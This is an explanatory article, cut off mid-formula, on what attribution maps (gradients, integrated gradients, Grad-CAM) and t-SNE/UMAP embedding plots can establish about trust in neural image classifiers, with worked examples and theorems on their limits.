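# What embedding plots and attribution maps establish about trust in neural classifiers

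## Attribution maps, embedding plots and justified trust

A neural image classifier assigns an image, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes its answer using a large number of weights, which are adjusted during training on labelled examples. A trained classifier can be very accurate while its developers cannot say why it gave a particular answer, since no single weight means much on its own. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to explain classifiers with pictures, and two kinds are common. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, marks how much each region of the input contributed to one prediction. An embedding plot is a scatter plot with one dot per input, arranged so that inputs the network encodes similarly tend to lie close together. Developers present both as reasons to trust a classifier, and experiments and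 theorems now bear on whether they are good reasons.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for wanting pictures of what a classifier relies on. The first is reassurance. The textbook asks readers to imagine ten AI doctors who all diagnose stomach cancer and recommend chemotherapy, and suggests that most people would want to see the cancer pointed out on the scan. The second is to find shortcuts before they cause failures. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. For example, a classifier meant to recognise cars may have learned to recognise highways, because the two appear together in the training photographs. Test photographs from the same source contain the same highways, so measured accuracy stays high, and the failure appears only when someone shows the model a car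 in a field.

### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, a colour image is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple non-linear function, most often one called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole network as one nested formula:

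$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x + b^1)\dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

Here $x$ is the image, $W^l$ and $b^l$ are the weights and constant offsets of layer $l$, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function.

An early network gives the formula some flesh. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a classifier on 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 classes. Its first five layers are convolutional, which means that each slides a set of small filters across its input and records, in one grid per filter, how strongly the filter responded at every position. Such a grid is a feature map, and it still has a left and a right, a top and a bottom. Further on, the network condenses everything into 4,096 numbers that no longer correspond to places in the image, and from these it computes 1,000 class scores. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores $S_c$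 into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

The class with the highest score was the right one for about 60% of the validation images, a good result in 2013.

An image's representation at an internal layer is the set of numbers that the layer computes for it. To make an embedding plot, someone records the 4,096 numbers for each of a few thousand images, then uses an algorithm (usually t-SNE or UMAP) to place each image as a dot on a flat page. If the dots for cats and the dots for lorries form separate clumps, the viewer is inclined to conclude that the network has learned the difference between cats and lorries. That conclusion is about many images at once and doesn't identify which parts of any one photograph mattered. An attribution map concerns a single prediction for a single image, so even a sensible-looking map guarantees nothing about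 the next image.

### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

The quantity that attribution is meant to measure has no agreed definition. Wang and colleagues point out that there is only one prediction to explain but an unknown contribution for every input feature, so infinitely many divisions of the credit are consistent with the prediction. Each method adds assumptions to select one of these divisions.

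The oldest of the methods in wide use takes the gradient, that is, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, in which the size of each weight plainly shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient at $I_0$. The map assigns to the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ the largest absolute gradient among its three colour values:

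$$M_{ij} = \max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network computes all these values, and the method needs no labels beyond those used in training. The maps contain information about where objects are. When the three researchers used them to draw boxes around objects in a localisation contest, their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on human-drawn boxes. However, the contest tested only whether the method could locate objects, which does not establish what the network relied on to classify them.

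Gradients are known to miss some inputs that determine a network's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would mark the only input as irrelevant, although it accounts for the entire output. Something similar happens in real classifiers when the evidence for a class is so strong that a little more of it doesn't change the output.

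Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. For photographs they use an all-black image. The method fades the photograph in from black along a straight line, takes the gradient at every stage, averages, and multiplies by the amount the pixel has changed:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

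Here $g_i(t)$ is the gradient of the network's output $F$ with respect to pixel value $i$ at the blended image $(1-t)\,x' + t\,x$. The blended image is the baseline at $t = 0$ and the photograph at $t = 1$.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. In the one-input example, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

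That agreement holds in general. The attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It lets a reader check that a map's attributions sum to the total difference, but not that each attribution is right. A method that assigned the whole difference to the top left pixel of every image would also be complete.

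How the total is divided among the features depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) demonstrates this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients credits each feature with one half. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature no credit and the second all of it. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, but each attribution explains the change in output from a different baseline. A viewer can't tell which change a heatmap explains unless its baseline is given. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula is zero wherever the photograph is black, so a black pixel receives no credit even if the network depends on its being black.

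The straight path from baseline to image is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the natural one and gave a uniqueness theorem for it, based on the requirement that interchangeable inputs receive equal credit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides other sets of axioms that do single out the method. Researchers still vary the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any other path also preserves completeness, though it may not treat interchangeable inputs equally. For a given baseline, completeness therefore fixes the sum of the attributions but not their distribution across the image, which is what a viewer sees.

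### Grad-CAM

Integrated gradients assigns a value to every pixel, and the result often looks like scattered specks. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), produces smooth blobs instead. It uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which they reason are late enough in the network to respond to meaningful parts of objects and early enough to retain position.

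The computation has two steps. For each feature map $A^k$, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions in the map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} g_k(p)$$

Here $g_k(p)$ is the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to the value of $A^k$ at position $p$.

Grad-CAM then adds the feature maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative values to zero:

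$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose the last layer has two 2×2 feature maps. The first is [[1, 0], [0, 2]], with weight 0.5. The second is [[0, 1], [1, 0]], with weight −0.3, so a stronger response in it lowers the class score.

- The first map times its weight is [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]].
- The second map times its weight is [[0, −0.3], [−0.3, 0]].
- Their sum is [[0.5, −0.3], [−0.3, 1]].
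- With negative values set to zero, the result is [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]].

The finished map shows a strong spot at the bottom right, a weaker one at the top left, and nothing in the other two corners. Those two corners held evidence against the class, but the last step made them look the same as corners with no evidence at all. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative regions because these probably belong to other objects in the picture, and leaving them in made the maps worse at locating the right one. This is sensible for finding the cat, but it hides the evidence against the class, which would help explain why the classifier hesitated between cat and dog.

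The averaging step discards information too. If the score rises with a feature map's value in one corner and falls equally fast with its value in another, the two gradients cancel and the weight is zero. The feature map is then left out of the heatmap, although the score depends on it in both places. Sarpong and Commey list this as a known way for Grad-CAM to misrepresent a prediction. They add that its values do not generally sum to any particular quantity, so it has no pixel-level counterpart to completeness. The resolution is also coarse. For the standard networks of 2016, the heatmap had 14 by 14 cells, and the coloured blob has soft edges because software stretched those cells over the full photograph.

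### Trust that follows reliability

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted their maps to help users place "appropriate trust" in a network, and many papers on explanation express a similar hope. Fewer of them define trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a person trusts a model when she believes that it will keep to some contract and accepts that she will be worse off if it does not. The contract might be to classify scans correctly, or to ignore an applicant's race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. People sometimes trust untrustworthy models and distrust trustworthy ones.

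Under their central definition, trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. They illustrate this with a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to build both good models and good-looking interfaces, so a user who judges by the interface will often end up trusting a good model. Her trust is still unwarranted, because she would go on trusting the model if someone quietly damaged it. The same reasoning provides a test, in which researchers measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. To test the effect of a picture, an experiment must also hold the other sources of information fixed, because users who can see the damaged model making mistakes will lose trust whatever the picture shows.

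Jacovi, Miller and colleagues use the term "warranted" trust and leave "justified" to sociology, where trust between people counts as justified if nobody betrayed it. Here, "justified trust" applies their idea to individual cases. It means reliance that follows the classifier's real reliability, high where the classifier is right and low where it is wrong. Their discussion of trust in correctness is consistent with this definition. They describe a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. An explanation that reveals the pattern lets a user rely on the model for the half of cases it gets right, although its overall accuracy is unchanged. Reliance is also useful because experimenters can observe it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes a physician as relying on a medical system when she accepts its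 predictions, which an experimenter can count.

Reported trust is the rating a participant gives when a questionnaire asks how much she trusts the system. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues say that this rating cannot separate warranted from unwarranted trust, and they doubt that it measures trust at all when the participant has nothing at stake. Liking an explanation is even weaker evidence of warranted trust. A participant may find a heatmap clear, attractive and satisfying, and then rely on the classifier exactly as she did before, or rely on it more in the wrong places. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study of a clinical display that could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

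An increase in trust can easily be mistaken for an improvement. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 cases, and users accept 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, which is 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. The developers then add an attribution map, and acceptance rises to 85% for both. For comparison, the table also includes a map that helps users tell right answers from wrong ones.

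| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 56 | 14 | 70% and 70% |
| Map that raises acceptance evenly | 68 | 17 | 85% and 85% |
| Map that helps users discern | 66 | 4 | 82.5% and 20% |

With the map in the second row, users accept twelve more right answers and three more wrong ones. They trust the classifier more but are no more discerning, since 80% of the answers they accept are right, as before.

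The users' results may improve even so. If there are only two classes, so that rejecting a wrong answer amounts to giving the right one, users without the map decide 62 cases correctly (56 accepted rightly and 6 rejected rightly), and users with it decide 71 correctly. A study that reported only these totals would appear to show that the map helped, but users would have decided 80 cases correctly by accepting every answer. The gain occurs only because the classifier is usually right. With a classifier that was right on 40 cases in 100, the same rise in acceptance would lower the users' score from 46 to 43. Only the map in the third row, with 82 correct decisions, beats accepting every answer. Experimenters have to report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers to show whether a map helps users tell them apart.

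### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* argues that because an explanation is itself the output of an algorithm, trust in it must also be warranted. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused the two, which they considered dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off than with no explanation. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they stress that an explanation can be plausible whether or not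 the model was right.

They therefore argue that nobody can establish faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good. People who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and people who do not know can only compare it with how they would have decided. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and showed a retinal photograph in which the credited pixels coincide with visible lesions. This is encouraging, since a specialist would look in the same places, but the agreement by itself cannot establish that the network did. Scoring maps against boxes that people have drawn around objects has the same weakness, and Sarpong and Commey make the same point about localisation scores in general. Such scoring can also give a faithful map a low score. In one of the 2017 examples, a photograph of a cabbage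 butterfly, integrated gradients also credited the leaf it sat on. A box around the butterfly would count those pixels as errors, but a network may well use leaves to recognise butterflies, in which case a map that left them out would be misleading. Similarly, if a classifier uses the shortcut of detecting cars by their highways, a faithful map will look wrong to people who expect it to credit the car, and the map they find most plausible will be false.

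An explanation's usefulness does not establish its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon find the explanations with real words more convincing, accept those predictions, and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its prediction. The example is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will help users, whatever the cause of the correlation.

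The two researchers also warned against judging explanations too strictly. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic who looks for an input on which the two differ will always find one. They called for measuring the degree of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, instead of labeling an explanation faithful or unfaithful. The field has not agreed on such a measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the substitutes they use rest on different assumptions.

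Three questions therefore apply to any picture offered as a reason to trust a classifier. The first is whether the picture depends on the model. If it would look much the same for a network that had learned nothing, it cannot be evidence of what this one has learned. The second is whether it shows something true about the model, since a picture can change whenever the model changes and still mark regions that played no part in the prediction. The third is whether it helps people judge better, by increasing their acceptance of right answers more than their acceptance of wrong ones. Even a perfectly faithful picture can fail this third test. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues give the example of a layman who can follow every step of a small decision tree on an expert subject but has no idea whether a good decision should take those steps.

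## Scatter plots and synthetic images of learned representations

When an embedding plot of a classifier's representations shows the classes in separate clusters, researchers often conclude that the network has learned good features. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) lists 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP to check a network's features, on subjects from deepfake detection to finding animals in drone photographs. If a network represents two classes differently, their dots should land in different places. Researchers are inferring the reverse, that dots in different places mean the network represents the classes differently, and whether this follows depends on how the algorithm places the dots.

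### How t-SNE and UMAP place the dots

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, converts the distances between representations into similarities and does the same for the distances between dots. It then moves the dots until the two sets of similarities agree as well as they can. The account here follows Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between the representations of images $i$ and $j$. Each image has a total similarity of 1 to share out among the others, and its nearest neighbours receive most of it:

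$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ determines how far the neighbourhood of image $i$ reaches. Users set it indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each image should have, and the algorithm finds the width that produces it. The entropy of an image's similarities, in bits, must equal the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, so an image equally similar to 30 others and with zero similarity to the rest would have a perplexity of exactly 30. The width is small where representations are crowded and large where they are sparse. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore look equally compact in the plot, and an image far from all the others still has roughly the chosen number of neighbours.

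The algorithm next averages the two directions, $P_{ij} = (P_{j|i} + P_{i|j})/2n$, so that the similarities of all pairs among the $n$ images add up to 1. For the dots $y_i$ on the page it uses a different curve:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve falls more slowly with distance than the Gaussian curve in the first formula, which lets moderately dissimilar groups spread out over the page instead of crowding into the middle. The mismatch between the two sets of similarities is their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

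$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

t-SNE shifts the dots little by little to reduce this cost, and stops when no small shift reduces it further.

The t-SNE loss penalises placing similar images far apart much more than placing dissimilar images close together. If two images are close neighbours, with $p = 0.2$, but their dots lie far apart, with $q = 0.02$, their term in the sum is $0.2 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.46. If two images have little in common, with $p = 0.02$, but their dots are close, with $q = 0.2$, the term is $0.02 \times \ln 0.1$, or about −0.05, which slightly reduces the loss. (Single terms can be negative, although the whole sum can't.) The second error still raises the loss indirectly, because the $q$ values add up to 1, and similarity given to unrelated dots leaves less for real neighbours. For images in distant clusters, $p$ is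 practically zero and so is the term, so the width of the gap between two clusters in a t-SNE plot means very little.

UMAP, which dates from 2018, starts by linking each representation to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, with a weight on each link. It then pulls linked dots together and pushes other pairs apart. In theory the main difference is in the cost. t-SNE treats the similarities of all pairs as a single probability distribution, whereas UMAP treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no question and adds a term for the "no":

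$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With the same numbers as before, separating the two neighbours adds a penalty of about 0.30 and placing the two unrelated images together adds about 0.15, so the formula now penalises the second error directly. In practice, the program departs from this formula to save time. It applies the pull only along links and the push only to a random sample of pairs, and Draganov and Dohn report that researchers needed several years to work out what the algorithm actually minimises.

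They also give examples in which UMAP behaves oddly. It produced much the same plot for a flat sheet of points, the sheet with a line of points sticking out of it, and the sheet with heavy noise in the third dimension. Adding 10 or 20 points to the surface of a rolled-up sheet changed the plot considerably, even though the sheet's shape stayed the same. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects data onto the directions in which they vary most, showed the changes to the flat sheet and was unaffected by the extra points on the rolled one.

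### Judging a network by its plot

Draganov and Dohn tested the common argument on a case where they knew the answer. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and made t-SNE and UMAP plots of its last convolutional layer at four points during training. The network's accuracy was about 70% at one point and above 90% at the other three. When they asked colleagues which plots came from the least accurate network, about half chose correctly.

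With four candidates, guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so the plots did contain some information about the network's quality, but not much. Half of the viewers could not tell a network that gets more than a quarter of the digits wrong from networks that get fewer than a tenth wrong, a difference that is obvious from their accuracy. The test was also informal. Draganov and Dohn describe the viewers only as "various coworkers" and don't say how many there were, so the 50% is a rough figure, and it comes from a single dataset.

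Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*. They used t-SNE to plot a trained image network's representations of photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Some photographs were ambiguous to the network, which divided its probability among several classes. t-SNE still placed many of these inside well-separated clusters, where they looked like clear cases. This matters for trust because a classifier is most likely to be wrong on ambiguous images, and a viewer of the plot would conclude that there were few of them.

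To find the cause, Liu and colleagues froze an existing t-SNE plot and added one new point, which they moved in small steps from the centre of one group of data to the centre of another. They found that the placement is discontinuous, so a small step in the data can move the point's dot from one cluster to another. Points that belong halfway between two groups are plotted at the edge of one or the other, which makes overlapping groups look separate. A second kind of discontinuity appears when the perplexity is too low, and it splits the plot into many small fragments even where the data have no clusters. In a test with 500 points from two overlapping groups, a perplexity of 5 produced such fragments, while a perplexity of 50 produced two overly tidy clusters.

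They propose two scores to flag these faults. The perturbation score measures how far a dot moves when its input changes moderately, and high values identified the ambiguous photographs that the plot had made look certain. The singularity score measures a dot's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes. It rises when the plot fragments, so users can use it to reject perplexities that are too low. Neither score needs class labels.

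### What a clustered t-SNE plot implies

Mathematicians had earlier proved that if data form compact, sufficiently well-separated clusters, t-SNE will plot them as separate clusters. The common argument depends on the converse, that a clustered plot implies clustered data. Bergam and colleagues proved that this inference is unsafe.

The silhouette score measures how clustered a dataset is. For one point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the dataset's score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and 0 when there is little separation. The theorem applies to any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points each, and to any factor $\epsilon$ above 0 and up to 1. There is always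 an impostor dataset with the same number of points, whose silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times the original and for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible final plots at every perplexity.

The proof uses the fact that adding the same constant $C$ to the squared distance between every pair of points doesn't change the similarities $P_{j|i}$ in the first formula above. The addition multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, and this factor cancels. t-SNE therefore treats the old and new distances identically.

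Suppose a dataset has two clusters, with points in the same cluster at distance 1 and points in different clusters at distance 2. Its silhouette score is 0.5. Adding a constant of 96 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 97 and 100, so the distances become 9.85 and 10, and the silhouette score drops to 0.015. All points are now almost equally far apart, yet t-SNE draws the same two clusters. Such a dataset can be built by giving each point an extra dimension of its own and moving it a fixed distance along that dimension. A network that computes 4,096 numbers per image has enough dimensions to allow this for a few thousand images.

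Bergam and colleagues show that, for two clusters of equal size, t-SNE can produce the same plot, with a perfect silhouette score of 1, from datasets whose own scores lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They also built an impostor dataset whose plot was practically indistinguishable from that of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells.

Adding a constant never changes which of two distances is larger, so each point in an impostor dataset keeps the same nearest neighbours, and a method that classified each image by its nearest neighbours would do equally well on both datasets. A clustered plot may therefore be right about which images belong together while greatly overstating how far apart the groups are. In the example, shifts of one or two per cent in the distances could reverse their order, and this would not be visible in the plot.

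A related theorem shows that t-SNE can be unstable. Any two plots it can produce for a given number of points, say one with ten crisp clusters and one that is a shapeless blob, can come from two datasets whose squared distances between points agree to within any chosen tolerance, however small. In both datasets, the points are almost equally far apart, a condition that high-dimensional data often come close to meeting. A histogram of the distances between a network's representations would show how close they come, and it takes far less work to make than a t-SNE plot.

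A single added point can also distort a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE showed as two clusters, and then added one point at the overall average. In so many dimensions, this point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. They also proved a more extreme result for a perplexity of 1, a setting nobody would choose in practice, where one added point makes a clustered dataset and an unclustered one impossible to tell apart. Their experiments show similar distortion at ordinary settings. The method of Liu and colleagues assumes that adding or removing one point hardly changes the plot. They checked this by deleting single images from sets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and the rest of the plot moved by only about 4%. The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues removed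 ordinary images, while Bergam and colleagues added a point in an unusually influential position.

t-SNE can also hide outliers. We can measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the rest of the data by the diameter of the rest. Bergam and colleagues proved that for large datasets this ratio can never exceed about 3.3 in a t-SNE plot, however large it is in the data, and in their experiments it seldom passed 0.2. Each point's similarities to the others must total 1, the quota described earlier, so t-SNE has to place even the most extreme outlier near other points. In a set of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. Someone who checks a plot for images unlike a classifier's training data could easily conclude by mistake that there are none.

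These theorems cover only t-SNE. In experiments, UMAP also produced nearly the same clusters for the blood cell data and its impostor, and it was just as unstable on almost equidistant points, but adding a single point disrupted its plots less.

### Limits on any flat plot

A better algorithm could not remove every fault. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) derive a limit for all methods that draw data in a constant number of dimensions. They describe a dataset only by which points are neighbours. A plot preserves the neighbourhoods if there is some radius $r$ such that every pair of neighbours is less than $r$ apart and every pair of non-neighbours is at least $\alpha r$ apart. If $\alpha$ is 1, a reader can find every point's neighbours by drawing a circle of radius $r$ around its dot, but if $\alpha$ is smaller, some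 non-neighbours may also fall inside the circle.

A flat plot can run out of room for an image's neighbours. Suppose an image has 100 neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. All 100 dots must lie within $r$ of the central one and, with $\alpha = 1$, at least $r$ from one another, but a flat page has room for only five such dots.

Snoeck and colleagues proved that for all but a vanishing fraction of the possible neighbour relations among $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to $\log n$, even if $\alpha$ is small. The number is much higher in ordinary Euclidean space with $\alpha = 1$, where a 1989 theorem they cite shows that nearly all neighbour relations need at least $n/15$ dimensions, or 200 for 3,000 images.

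Nearly all the relations counted in these theorems resemble one in which a coin toss decides whether each pair are neighbours, so every point has about $n/2$ neighbours. In an embedding plot each image has perhaps 15 or 30. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also studied relations in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. The dimension needed still grows, a little more slowly than $\log n$, but in Euclidean space a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n$ is now enough. Strong clusters don't generally remove the problem. The theorems don't prove that any particular plot is wrong, since some relations fit on a page, such as those between points along a line or a ring. They also concern only local neighbourhoods. Snoeck and colleagues point out that a plot can misplace many neighbours and still show the overall clusters correctly, so their result is compatible with the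 earlier proofs in favour of t-SNE.

### The case for plots as exploration

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists including one of UMAP's inventors, defends embedding plots. It accepts that every plot distorts, but argues that plots belong to exploratory analysis, where researchers look for the unexpected and then test what they notice by other means. In the reviewers' own work, plots of research abstracts revealed clusters of retracted papers, and other plots exposed duplicated samples and wrong labels. Analysts also use embedding plots to group attribution maps and look for shortcuts. None of these discoveries depended on the plot being accurate, because anyone who notices a suspicious cluster can easily check the underlying files.

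The reviewers add that clustering algorithms, which attract less criticism, arguably distort data more, since they force every point into a discrete group. Evidence also suggests that the plots preserve part of the local structure. Draganov and Dohn cite a comparison in which t-SNE and UMAP kept neighbours together better than most older methods but distorted distances more, and their own measurements support this. Agreement was best for the closest neighbours and declined steadily for those further away.

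This defence doesn't cover the many people who use the plots as confirmation, for example by arguing that a network has learned good features because its classes form clusters. They skip the separate test that de Bodt and colleagues require. De Bodt and colleagues themselves recognise that a visual impression is immediate and hard to shake off even when it is misleading. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson had warned in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016) that the images are "tempting to misread". Cashman, Keller and colleagues read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business for *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), and found that misinterpretation was still common. Many researchers first check that a plot shows the groups they expect, take this as a sign that the data and the method are sound, and then use the same plot to generate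 new hypotheses, even though a plot that exaggerates clusters would easily pass the first check.

### Checks on the representations themselves

People can measure most of what they want to learn from an embedding plot on the original representations. The most basic check tests the plot itself by counting how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours among the representations are also among its ten nearest neighbours in the plot. Two standard measures separate the possible errors. Trustworthiness falls when dots are close although their images are not neighbours in the original representations, and continuity falls when neighbouring images have distant dots. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) points out that such scores are useful for comparing plots but hard to interpret on their own, and that they depend on how many neighbours one counts. Since they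 ignore class labels, they also can't explain why an expected cluster is missing.

van der Hoorn and colleagues propose a check that needs no plot. Both t-SNE and UMAP begin by computing which images are neighbours and how strongly, and only afterwards place the dots. One can stop after the first stage and compare the neighbours with the class labels. The precision of image $i$ is the share of its total link weight that goes to images of its own class:

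$$\text{precision}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in S_i} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in N_i} w_{ij}}$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of all its neighbours, $S_i$ the neighbours with the same label, and $w_{ij}$ the weight of a link. If a photograph of a cat has links of weight 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 to other cats and one of weight 0.2 to a dog, its precision is 0.8. Recall is the fraction of the other images in the same class that the image is linked to. If there are 999 other cats, the photograph's recall is 0.3%, which is low only because each image has few links. Analysts need both numbers, because precision alone favours neighbourhoods so small that the classes break into fragments.

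Precision and recall together help to locate a fault. If precision is high and recall is adequate but the plot shows no clusters, the fault lies in how the plot places the dots. If precision is low at every reasonable neighbourhood size, the representations themselves mix the classes, and a tidy plot would be misleading.

Another precaution is to repeat the plot with different random starting layouts and several perplexities, since t-SNE can stop at many different arrangements. A cluster that appears in one run and disappears in the next deserves no confidence. Even a gap that reappears in every run can be exaggerated, because the impostor datasets have the same possible plots as the originals.

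One can test whether clusters exist by running a clustering algorithm on the representations instead of on the plotted dots. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, did this for a network that decodes radio signals, using summaries of each layer's activity and an algorithm that leaves a point unassigned if it lies in no dense region. They found no strong clusters. With settings that assigned as many points as possible, nearly all the points fell into one large group. A UMAP plot showed a continuous band ordered by how noisy the signal was, which makes sense for a radio receiver. When they clustered the data after reducing its dimensions with UMAP, the results varied erratically from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the settings that earlier work recommended left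 73% to 95% of the photographs in no cluster. Other settings left out fewer photographs, so clustering results, like plots, depend on choices that a reader needs to know about.

A more direct test of whether a network has learned good features is to train a simple classifier, such as a linear one, on the representations of some images and measure its accuracy on others. High accuracy means that the representations contain the information needed to separate the classes, in a form that a simple classifier can use. The network already applies such a classifier to the last layer before the class scores, so its ordinary test accuracy, which the developers already have, measures how well that layer separates the classes more precisely than a cluster plot does.

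Even high accuracy doesn't show that training produced the separation, because some datasets are easy to separate from the start. Van der Hoorn and colleagues mention that people expect ten clusters from a plot of MNIST itself, with no network involved, so ten clusters in a plot of a network's representations may have little to do with what it has learned. To check this, researchers can make the same plot and train the same simple classifier using representations from a randomised network, a control they also use for attribution maps. Only the difference between the trained and randomised networks' results is evidence of learning.

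None of these checks can detect a shortcut. A network that recognises cars by the highways they are on will still produce a neat cluster of cars, high precision and an accurate linear classifier on photographs like those in its training data.

### Images that excite a single unit

Embedding plots show where images lie in relation to one another, but not what the network responds to in them. Feature visualisation tries to show this with synthetic images. It concerns one unit at a time, which may be a single number in a layer or a whole feature map. The algorithm starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats this many times. A gradient map displays much the same kind of gradient as a picture, whereas here the algorithm uses it to alter the image. With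 $a(x)$ for the unit's activation on image $x$, it looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

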